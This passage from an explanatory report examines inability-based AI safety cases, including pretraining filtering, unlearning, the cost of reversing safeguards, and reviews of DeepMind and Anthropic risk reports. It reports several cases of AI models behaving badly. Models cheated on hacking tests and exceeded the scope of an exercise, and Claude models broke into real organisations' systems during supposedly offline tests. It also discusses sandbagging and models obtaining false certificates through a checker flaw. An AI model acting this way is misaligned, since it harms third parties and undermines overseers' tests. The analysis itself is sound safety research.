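Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning is a record, but it isn't a lot. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one such attack would cost about $50 in computing time, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100.

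The estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text, but getting it may be the main obstacle. The test questions and documents that O'Brien and colleagues used cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only a fairly harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wants a model's help with a pathogen because they lack the expertise will struggle to assemble good training text on pathogens.

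Filtering gives much less protection when the missing material is easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that process protein sequences instead of sentences. They removed viral proteins from the training data, which made the models worse at filling in hidden parts of viral protein sequences and made the larger ones worse at predicting how mutations affect those proteins. Performance on other proteins was almost unchanged. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences then restored both abilities. The most expensive case was restoring the largest model's ability to fill in sequences, which cost between $47 and $79 for a model with 3 billion weights.

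The filter also affected some viruses more than others. In the largest model, most of the loss came from retroviruses, while predictions about mutations in the family that includes influenza hardly changed. A developer who looked only at the average might think the filter had removed knowledge of influenza when it had not.

An inability claim allows for modification within a budget, so a filtered model can count as unable when the budget is $10 but able when it is $100. The *Deep Ignorance* models come closer to truly lacking a capability than any model produced by unlearning, but a developer who publishes the weights still has to say how much money and what data an attacker would need to add it.

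### Filtering words instead of documents

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole document, even if it is an article about hydroponic farming that mentions *E. coli* once, or a report on the war in Syria that includes a paragraph about a tropical disease. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens from the training data. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject, while preserving knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

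The experiment had two versions. In one, the model still processed the medical words but was not trained to predict them. In the other, which worked better, a placeholder replaced the words, so the model never encountered them.

The largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, was trained on text with the medical words replaced. It predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one 7,000th of the computing. When whole documents were filtered out instead, the fraction was about one 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and their free-form answers to patients' questions were often nonsense, such as a claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

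Filtering tokens also made the knowledge harder to restore. At the largest model size, restoring it took 13 times as much medical text after token filtering as after RMU, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with gradient ascent during pretraining. They removed the fifth of the training text with the most medical content. Then, after every 50 steps of ordinary training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

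| Weights in the model | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, DETER made relearning about 20 times as slow as document filtering alone did, although Glarou and Jaggi used a gentler setting at that size than for the smaller models. So a model can be harder to teach than one that was never trained on the subject. Unlearning after pretraining added little at any size.

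All these figures are small. Two million tokens is the length of perhaps 15 or 20 novels, and about 0.01% of what the largest model had processed in pretraining. The *Deep Ignorance* models withstood far more, 305 million tokens, but the two experiments measured recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi counted the knowledge as restored once the model could predict medical text, which may only require picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers. O'Brien and colleagues required correct answers to factual questions, which probably takes much more training.

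The two medical experiments also gave different results for how much token filtering slows relearning compared with document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures imply that relearning is nearly nine times as slow, while Glarou and Jaggi found a factor of about two. The experiments differed in model size and in how much text they removed, so neither factor reliably predicts what a developer would get with a much larger model.

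### Collecting knowledge in one place and deleting it

Filtering depends on finding the dangerous text, and the model still learns from any that is missed. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a method that tolerates some of these mistakes. They set aside a small part of the network for the unwanted subject and deleted that part when training ended.

The researchers tested the method by trying to remove knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer of the network, they reserved a few dozen of several thousand units, along with one of the 32 components that relate words to each other. On articles labelled as biology, training adjusted only the reserved part. On some of the other articles, they switched the reserved part off so that the rest of the network learned to work without it. They trained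 the model normally on everything else. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

The method tolerates labelling errors because, once the reserved part has begun to specialise in biology, an unlabelled biology article mostly adjusts that part too. Shilov and colleagues measured this by removing Spanish from a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. They left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, all of which the model would have learned from if they had used a filter instead. After the deletion, the model knew only about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

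In the Wikipedia experiment, restoring the deleted knowledge took 350 steps, compared with 50 for a model treated with RMU. It took 325 steps with a filter that removed only biology articles, and 350 with a stricter one that also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The deletion method matched the stricter filter while preserving more knowledge of those neighbouring subjects, so it seems to leave the model close to lacking the deleted knowledge. The method needed about 5% more computing to reach the same general ability.

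The models in these experiments were tiny by current standards, and the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. Encouragingly, as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the rest of the network. But the largest model was still about a hundred times smaller than the *Deep Ignorance* models.

The method also gives the developer both a complete model, which might go to vetted biologists, and one with the capability removed, from a single training run. The developer has to guard the complete model as carefully as any other dangerous model.

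### Copying a suppressed model into a fresh one

Distillation means training one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a teacher and then distilled it into a student with random starting weights. The teacher still had the unwanted ability in its weights, but its outputs no longer showed that ability, so the student had little of it to copy. The students relearned Korean, or multiplication and division, much more slowly than their teachers did, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model that had never encountered the material.

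Training a student from nothing is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the teacher's weights and repairing them by distillation. The starting point for the repair is

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ stands for the weights after unlearning, $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets the scale of the noise. With $\alpha$ at 0, nothing changes. With both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ at 1, the student starts from random weights. The more damage the researchers did, the harder the ability was to restore and the more computing the repair took. Their strongest setting resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered text, for 60% to 80% of the computing. It also required labels for only 0.01% of the training text, whereas a filter has to sort all of it.

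The results were weaker on a realistic task. Lee and colleagues used the method to remove knowledge related to biological and cyber weapons from a Google model with about 2 billion weights. It again slowed relearning, but the model's score on a broad test of knowledge fell by about 5%. Other methods had a similar trade-off between safety and general ability. The researchers were able to run only a very short repair, which may explain the loss.

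### Which of build A's limits are real

The bank used none of these methods on build A. It fine-tuned a general model on support logs, and might assume that the model could therefore do only support work.

Fine-tuning may hide a capability without removing it. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain et al. (2023) trained models on artificial tasks simple enough that they could inspect what changed inside. They found that fine-tuning rarely altered a model's existing abilities. It usually added a small change on top, which they called a wrapper, that made those abilities seem to have changed or disappeared. When they trained the model further on a task where a hidden ability was useful, the ability returned within a few steps.

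Artificial tasks differ greatly from the work of a bank's help desk, but the later experiments support the same conclusion. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model also had a wrapper, which hid its Korean almost perfectly. Build A is therefore probably a general model that has learned to sound like the bank's staff. It might still write code or discuss share prices if a customer found the right prompt, which would mean these abilities are suppressed rather than absent.

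Customers can't fine-tune build A, so they can't make it relearn a capability. But if the bank updates the model every year with new logs, it may bring back one that last year's tests didn't find. Jain and colleagues also warn that fine-tuning on a superficially unrelated task can strip away a model's safety wrapper. The bank's own training may therefore have weakened refusals that the original developer put in, leaving build A more willing than its base model to help with something harmful.

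Leaving data out of fine-tuning can make a model unable to do something, but only if the data was also missing from pretraining. The support logs contain little about shares, but the web pages in a typical pretraining collection contain a great deal. For build A to lack knowledge of investment, the bank would need a base model whose developer had filtered that subject out. The bank could hardly use such a model, because the filtering would probably also remove much of the material on interest and inflation, which its assistant has to explain.

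A model can also lack a capability because it is small. Rathi and Radford could not use medical exam questions to compare their smaller models, because even the unfiltered ones did too badly for any difference to show. Build A's poor planning may be an inability of this kind. If so, no prompt will make it a good planner, though better training might.

Vyas and Stoev (2026), in *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models*, describe an extreme example of weakness acting as a safeguard. In their system, a language model proposes a design, such as an electronic filter or a strand of DNA, and ordinary software checks it against the laws of physics. They gave three models 25 physically impossible goals. The checking software in this test had a flaw that let the model supply some of the values the software was supposed to verify. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash obtained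 two false certificates and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B obtained one.

Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion weights, obtained none. In all 25 trials it exchanged messages with the checker and then stopped without reaching a verdict, so it never identified the goals as impossible. Vyas and Stoev conclude that a model too weak to be useful is for that reason "too weak to be dangerous".

That holds for the false certificates in their test, but this kind of safety is fragile. A model that finishes about one time in nine could still fail twenty-five times in a row. Vyas and Stoev also suggest adding software that detects when a model has stalled and prompts it to continue. This would probably make weak models more useful, but with the flawed checker it might also enable them to get false certificates.

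Weakness gives less protection against bad investment advice than against a false certificate, because giving bad advice takes only a sentence, while producing a certificate requires completing a sequence of steps. Build A is also unlikely to be as weak as Llama 3.1 8B was in this test, since the bank wouldn't launch an assistant that never finished anything.

### What removal costs

Removing a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject usually damages its knowledge of related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, document filtering raised the error on biology questions by about a third as much as on medical ones. DETER was more selective, raising it by about a seventh as much, but did more damage to biology overall. Rathi and Radford's token filtering also slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology, though not of other sciences. A developer who removes knowledge of dangerous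 viruses should expect the model to become less helpful to people who develop vaccines.

Labelling errors add to the loss of harmless material. Shilov and colleagues report that the *Deep Ignorance* classifier catches 98% of hazardous biology documents, but that only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous, so more than half of what it removes could have stayed. A classifier that flagged fewer documents would keep more of the harmless ones but miss more of the dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues add that training text comes in many languages, and that whether a passage is harmful often depends on its context.

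Even a few missed passages can matter. When Rathi and Radford added errors to their labels, a small increase made filtering much less effective. They could compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, but this somewhat weakened the model's other capabilities. They also worry that very capable models may learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through. The models in the filtering experiments were too small to test this, since the largest language model had 6.9 billion weights.

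Ignorance can also make a model harder to control. Developers may want a model to decline questions on the missing subject rather than make up an answer. Rathi and Radford trained their filtered models to refuse medical questions but answer others. The model trained on data with medical tokens removed learned this better than an unfiltered model, but the one trained on filtered documents learned it badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model can still use dangerous material that somebody puts in its prompt.

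Most of these methods are available only to organisations that train models from scratch. Filtering adds little to their training costs. A bank that starts from another organisation's model can choose a supplier that filters, but it can't add the filtering afterwards.

Filtering also seems to work better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, according to Bengio and colleagues. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on text without toxic content, and found that they did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered models. In some earlier tests, such models had been easier to attack with prompts.

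O'Brien and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. Detailed scientific facts appear in only a small share of documents, and a model can't work out the facts if those documents are missing. Insulting someone or trying to comply with a harmful request takes no precise knowledge, so a model can learn to do either from almost any text. It may even need some examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

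Both of the bank's forbidden acts are closer to behaviours than to bodies of knowledge. Build A could probably still write a transfer request from a description in its prompt, no matter what a filter had removed from its training data. Even if its base model had been trained on nothing about investment, build A could still tell a customer to buy a fund, with even less information about whether that was a good idea.

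## Showing that a system is unable

A developer may have filtered a subject out of a model's training data, or may believe that the model is too weak to do harm. In either case, regulators and customers will want a reason to agree that the model is unable to do harm. Operators in other dangerous industries provide a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, safety cases were first formally used in Britain's nuclear industry in 1965, and an operator is supposed to maintain one from the start of development until the system goes out of service.

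### Four kinds of argument

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sorts the arguments an AI developer could make for a system's safety into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any setting it could realistically be in, including an unmonitored server with plenty of computing power. In a control argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the outcome given the restrictions around it. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause the outcome but claims that it won't, because it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, people rely on AI advisers to judge whether other AI systems are safe, after establishing that the advisers' judgement is at least as good as that of human experts.

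Under this scheme, build A's missing transfer function supports a control argument, while relying on the rule in build B's prompt requires a trustworthiness argument. Build A's poor planning is the best candidate for a true inability.

Clymer and colleagues expect developers to rely on the arguments in the order given as AI systems become more powerful. The inability argument comes first because it is the easiest to make. A developer who can show that a model is too weak to do harm doesn't need to know anything about its motives or employ people to watch it. This argument is also the first to stop working, because it depends on a weakness that the developer is spending heavily to remove. A control argument can still hold as capability increases if the restrictions improve too, and a trustworthiness argument doesn't depend on weakness.

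As systems become more capable, developers can eventually no longer claim that they would be harmless without restrictions, but safety arguments still rely partly on inability. To show that restrictions will hold, a developer has to show that neither the system nor its users can get round them, which is an inability claim about a smaller set of acts. AISI's *Safety case template for 'inability' arguments* likewise predicts that arguments for more capable systems will usually still contain some claims of this kind.

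### From a risk to a test

AISI wrote its template with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. The full version, *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024), shows how a developer could argue that a model is too weak to add much to the danger of cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues point out that developers were already making this argument implicitly whenever they tested a model for dangerous abilities, found none and released it.

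The top-level claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues do not put a number on "unacceptable", because they think nobody can yet calculate such a risk reliably and a figure would suggest more rigour than exists. They divide attacks into conventional and novel ones. Nobody can list novel attacks in advance, so the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new appears, and take the model offline in an emergency. That promise means little for an open-weight model. Even a developer that hosts its model has a strong commercial incentive not to switch it off.

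For conventional attacks, the developer lists risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. In the worked example, the AI system helps someone with technical skills but no security training find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure as well as a cybersecurity apprentice could. The developer needs to examine only the easiest ways of causing unacceptable harm, on the theory that a system that is no help with those will be no help with harder ones.

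Nobody can test the model on a real power station, so the developer next chooses proxy tasks. Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag exercises, hacking tasks like those in which AISI caught models cheating. One set covers finding weaknesses and another covers exploiting them. To set the threshold, the developer measures how well people at each skill level do with only an internet search to help them. If a non-expert with the model scores as well as an apprentice without it, the model has crossed the threshold.

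The developer then runs the tests in more than one way. People might work through the exercises in conversation with the model, or the model might attempt them alone, using software that lets it act as an agent. Both matter, because a skilled attacker could build an agent that does better than a person asking questions. If every score is below the pass mark, the developer can argue from the scores to the tasks, from the tasks to the risk models, and from the risk models to the main claim.

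Any step in the argument could be wrong, and the template has a place to record such doubts, which safety engineers call defeaters. For example, governments keep some attack methods secret, so the list of risk models may be missing an easy one. Evaluators under pressure to release a product may choose tasks that the model happens to do badly on. Goemans and colleagues suggest outside review of the choice of tasks, but they say more research is needed on which defeaters matter most and how to deal with them.

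A bank could use the same steps on a small scale. Suppose it is considering giving build A a few harmless account functions and wants to claim that the model can't plan well enough to combine them into a payment to a stranger. The risk model is a customer who asks for such a payment. As a proxy task, the bank could connect build A to dummy functions, including one that adds a second account holder, and ask for results that require using two of them in the right order. If build A fails even the easiest of these tasks, the bank has some evidence for its claim. It still has to argue that its staff prompted the model as well as its most persistent customer would, and that next year's fine-tuning won't make build A better at planning.

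### Why a failed test is not enough

A model can fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers didn't bring the ability out, or because it wasn't trying. The score is the same in all three cases, so testers can only infer that the model lacks the ability.

The strength of the inference depends on the test and on what people had reason to believe beforehand. Let $p$ be the chance, before testing, that the model has the ability, and let $s$ be the chance that the test would reveal it if so. If a model without the ability always fails, the chance that a model has the ability after failing is

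$$q = \frac{p(1-s)}{1-ps}$$

This is the same $q$ that set the ceiling on the risk from a mistaken inability claim. Some invented numbers show how it behaves:

| Chance of the ability before testing | Chance after failing a thorough test ($s$ = 90%) | Chance after failing a weak test ($s$ = 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 80% | 29% | 67% |

If everyone expects a model to fail, even a weak test leaves little doubt that it lacks the capability. But if the previous version nearly passed and the new one is larger and better trained, the developer is near the bottom of the table, where even a thorough test leaves a chance of more than one in four that the model has the capability. AISI likewise considers the template a good argument for systems of low capability, but says that confidence in it should fall as test scores approach the threshold,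 because small errors in the tests or the threshold then start to matter.

Testers raise $s$ mainly through elicitation, the effort to bring out the best performance a model is capable of. Goemans and colleagues match the amount of effort to how capable the attacker is. Modest elicitation may be enough if the attacker is an amateur. For a capable criminal group, the testers should try many prompts, give the model tools, build agent software around it and fine-tune it on the task, stopping only when more effort brings little improvement. A hostile government might still have better training data than the testers, so the template sets the pass mark low enough to leave a margin.

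Clymer and colleagues add that the testers must be roughly as good as users at finding harmful strategies. This is hard for a small team testing for a few weeks, when users may number in the millions and have a year to search.

Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, is a different problem because more effort of the same kind may not solve it. A model that recognised a test and had some reason to appear weak could fail on purpose. In the formula, $s$ would then fall to zero and $q$ would equal $p$, so the developer would learn nothing from the test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought that the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but that assessment is now two years old.

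Fine-tuning is the main defence against both sandbagging and poor elicitation. Testers train the model on worked solutions, which pushes it to succeed whether or not it had been holding back. Goemans and colleagues argue that a model could get round this training only if its abilities had jumped suddenly, and that developers can watch for jumps by comparing each model's performance with the last. Fine-tuning can still miss an ability if the model would have solved the task in a way the worked solutions don't show. A failure after fine-tuning is therefore strong evidence that the model can't use the strategies in the training examples, but weaker evidence that it can't succeed with others.

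### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, which they define as an AI system covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. Scheming is a more speculative danger than cyberattack. They set out to show that Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's leading model, could not cause severe harm by scheming when Google used it internally.

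The case has two premises. The first is that a model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, an understanding of what it is and the surroundings it is working in, to cause severe harm by scheming. The second is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If both premises are true, Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm by scheming, regardless of the model's goals.

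Phuong and colleagues supported the first premise largely by comparing AI systems with employees. Ordinary oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would need similar skill to do the same. They tested the second premise with two sets of proxy tasks, one for each ability, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show either ability.

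*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) reports a review by six outsiders who set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. Their approach was much like one that Clymer and colleagues had recommended, in which independent experts write a "risk case" against any system whose developer presents a safety case, because the developer's argument may leave out dangers that nobody in the company thought of.

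Their most concrete objection is to the comparison with employees. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither failure required any talent for deception, because the people involved had access to a system where one bad change could do great damage, and the usual checks didn't catch it.

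These are good counter-examples to the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. They are less direct evidence about scheming, because both were accidents and a schemer has to get a harmful change past review on purpose. But passing off a harmful change as an honest mistake probably takes much less stealth than the most skilled humans have. Only the CrowdStrike accident meets the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion in losses.

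Barrett and colleagues also could not tell which system the case was about. "Gemini 2.5 Pro" might mean the language model alone, or the model together with its tools, long-term memory and the software that runs it as an agent. "Internal deployment" might mean use by a few research teams or use throughout a company with about 185,000 employees that runs Search, Android and Gmail. Test scores that are reassuring under the narrow readings could be nearly irrelevant under the broad ones.

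Barrett and colleagues' objection about time may be the hardest to answer. Understanding its surroundings makes a model more useful, and so do some of the skills that underlie stealth, so Google is working to add the abilities whose absence makes the model safe. Makers of fireproof materials face no such demand from customers to remove the property that makes their product safe. Barrett and colleagues wanted the safety case to state which observations would invalidate it, but they found no such statement.

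The reviewers found moderate support in the test results for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the abilities on those particular tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacked them in real use. The tests for situational awareness were narrow, the stealth tests overlapped with one another, and nothing proved that the model had not been sandbagging. The reviewers also doubt that observing a model's behavior can ever be enough on its own for a decision with such high stakes.

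These criticisms judge the paper by the standard of a real release decision, but Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether Google ever used it for one. If it was a research exercise, many of the gaps are forgivable. Barrett and colleagues praised the paper's clear structure and its openness about its weak points, and they attributed its shortcomings to the state of the field rather than to Google DeepMind in particular.

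A company that buys a model is in a worse position than the reviewers were. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) imagines a robotics firm that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. It treats the Gemini case as if the supplier had provided it with the model. The paper concludes that customers would benefit from building on such a document, but that developers of the most advanced models don't currently supply them. The bank would have the same problem with build B, and would have to run its own tests or rely on the supplier's claims.

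### How the argument has weakened at the frontier

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out the possibility that the model would substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It had ruled this out for every earlier model. Anthropic had not confirmed that Opus 4 could give such help, but an inability argument fails once the developer can no longer rule out the capability. The company therefore released the model with stricter safeguards and relied on those.

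Other inability claims about the same model still held. In a pilot risk report that October, Anthropic (2025) determined that Opus 4 had not crossed a separate threshold for automating AI research. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) put the risk that misaligned actions by the company's models would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". An inability argument can therefore stop holding for one capability while it still holds for others, so a developer may be relying on safeguards against one danger and on the model's inability against another.

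By August 2026 the argument for low risk from misalignment had come to combine several kinds of claim. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which roughly means abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. This is an inability claim, though a much weaker one than "cannot". The report then makes claims about trustworthiness, such as that severe hidden misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely, followed by claims about control, that safeguards would probably limit the damage. It also includes Claude's own review of the assessment, which is a small step towards deference.

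Anthropic acknowledges that its models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, that those capabilities might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than it thinks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the company raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The blog also notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated: the models now score near the top. Such tests can no longer support a claim that a model is unable to do the work, because the model would have to fail them.

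METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the misalignment section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

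Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

The reviewers' reasoning is still awkward for Anthropic. The company gave several reasons for thinking the risk was low, and the reviewers relied mostly on inability, which becomes a weaker reason with each new model. If they are right, the finding of low risk applies to the models of July 2026 and is little evidence about those of 2027. Clymer and colleagues expected developers to be relying on control and trustworthiness by the time inability arguments stopped holding. On METR's account, inability arguments are weakening before the others are strong enough to replace them.

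The same thing is happening with automated research, where METR had far more access to Anthropic's data. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

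### Which claim is harder to prove, and which fails more visibly

Anyone who claims that a system is unable to do something has to search for a way past the limit about as hard as an attacker would. A rule has to hold only on average, so a large sample of realistic conversations can provide much of the evidence that the system follows it.

Tests can miss rare inputs. Clymer and colleagues point out that tests can also mislead because real users may try harder than the testers did or behave differently. A model might also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested.

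That last possibility undermines tests of whether a model will follow a rule more than tests of whether it lacks an ability. A tester who suspects that a model is hiding an ability can fine-tune it to succeed and see whether the ability appears. There is no equivalent test for a rule. Fine-tuning a model to break a rule shows only that someone can train it to, not whether the original model would have broken the rule when unobserved. For a model that might be working against its developer, inability is therefore easier to check, even though it is the stronger claim. For an ordinary bank assistant that makes honest mistakes, the rule is easier to check.

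A missing capability and a rule against using a capability also fail differently. Breaches of a rule tend to show up in testing, a few at a time, and people can count them. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope of an AISI hacking exercise in 9 of 43 runs, with effects on real people and organisations. That is a bad result, but it gives a rate of about one in five, which a developer can compare with the next model's rate.

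A false claim that a system is unable to do something is hard to detect, because until the ability appears, the record looks the same as it would if the claim were true. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models supposedly lacked access rather than skill. The models were working on hacking exercises that were supposed to be cut off from the internet, and they had been told this. A configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into real systems belonging to other organisations. Anthropic didn't find one of these break-ins, from January 2026, until August. An earlier search through about 141,000 transcripts had missed it because it left out a set of test runs that turned out to have internet access.

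Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of a connection, such as public web addresses, and found no other case as serious. So when a system is wrongly thought to be unable to do something, the mistake can be easy to recognise once someone has a reason to look for the right sign.

A single counter-example is also enough to disprove a claim of inability. If build A combines two dummy functions into a payment even once, the bank can no longer claim that it can't. But one breach by build B is compatible with a rule that works 9,999 times in 10,000, and staff might argue for weeks about whether the breach rate has risen.

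With little effort, the bank can make it easier to notice when a supposed inability is false. It could log every time build A writes something that looks like a transfer request, even though no function exists to carry it out, and repeat the planning test whenever it retrains the model. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to do something similar for the most powerful systems by monitoring whether a safety case still holds and withdrawing approval as soon as it doesn't.

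## When a weak model can call tools or stronger models

A test of build A's planning applies only to build A with the tools and models the bank had connected to it on the day of the test. Adding a tool can make the result out of date even if the model's weights stay the same, because the tool may supply the ability the model lacks.

| Tool | What it supplies | An inability it could undo |
|---|---|---|
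| Search engine or document store | Knowledge | A filtered model's ignorance of a subject |
| Calculator or code interpreter | Skill | Unreliable arithmetic |
| Browser or payment function | Action | Having no way to move money |
| Stronger model | Judgement | Poor planning |

The categories overlap, since a model can use a browser to look things up as well as to click buttons, and a stronger model supplies knowledge and skill as well as judgement. They are still useful because a tool removes an inability only if it supplies what the model lacks. A calculator, for example, won't help a model that knows no virology. Anyone who relies on an inability for safety should therefore ask which tools would supply what is missing, and whether the system could get one by itself, which would make the capability reachable.

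### Giving a filtered model the missing text

O'Brien and colleagues, who had filtered the biology behind biological weapons out of their models' training text, also tested the effect of putting the missing knowledge in the prompt. They had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without help and that a non-expert would find hard at first but trivial after reading the abstract. The models answered them both "closed-book", from memory, and "open-book", with the abstract in the prompt.

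In the open-book test, the filtered models did well, as did the model trained on unfiltered text. The filtered models had not learned this subject from thousands of steps of fine-tuning, but they could answer a question about it when given the right paragraph.

This was mainly a test of reading, because the researchers had already found the passage containing the answer. Somebody with a real project would have to know which papers to look for, and the model would have to combine information from them. The models were also small and hadn't been trained to follow instructions. So the result shows that filtering doesn't stop a model from using a text, but it doesn't show that a search engine would make a filtered model an expert.

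Circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, was a partial remedy. Filtered models that had also undergone circuit breaking resisted answering correctly even when given a passage containing the answer, presumably because circuit breaking interferes with how the model handles the subject, wherever the text comes from. The two methods complement each other because filtering withstands fine-tuning but not a supplied passage, and the reverse is true of circuit breaking.

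No defence stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. The fine-tuning probably undid the circuit breaking, so the model could use the passage in place of the knowledge that filtering had removed.

O'Brien and colleagues add two qualifications. The first is that a person who can attach a search tool to a model can also use the tool directly, so the model may not help much. This is convincing when the person needs a single fact, but less so when the hard part is understanding and combining forty papers, which a capable model would be good at.

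The other qualification is that a company hosting its own model could use this weakness to its advantage. It could train a model without the dangerous knowledge and connect it to a database of that knowledge only when a trusted user, such as a vaccine researcher, is asking. Everyone else would get the model without the database. This isn't possible with an open-weight model, because whoever downloads it decides what to connect to it.

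### How two safe additions can be unsafe together

A model with both defences could withstand either attack alone, but not the two together. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a simple mathematical account of how this can happen when people assemble AI systems from parts.

Suppose we list every capability a system might have, along with rules for how some capabilities lead to others. A rule $(S, T)$ means that a system with every capability in the set $S$ can also obtain every capability in the set $T$. The closure of a starting set $A$, written $\operatorname{cl}(A)$, is the smallest set containing $A$ to which the rules add nothing. We can compute it by starting with $A$ and repeatedly adding the results of every rule whose conditions are met, until nothing changes.

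Spera's example is a travel assistant that starts with two capabilities, understanding a request and looking up the customer's profile. Understanding the request lets it search for flights and hotels and check visa rules. The searches and the profile together let it find the best price, which leads to the bookings. After a few rounds it can offer a discounted package, which requires a flight, a hotel and an insurance quote together. The closure of the original two capabilities contains twelve.

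Let $F$ be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set $A$ is safe if its closure contains nothing in $F$. Spera's main theorem is that the union of two safe sets can be unsafe.

The proof needs only three capabilities, $u_1$, $u_2$ and $f$, where $f$ is forbidden, and a single rule, that $u_1$ and $u_2$ together give $f$. Then

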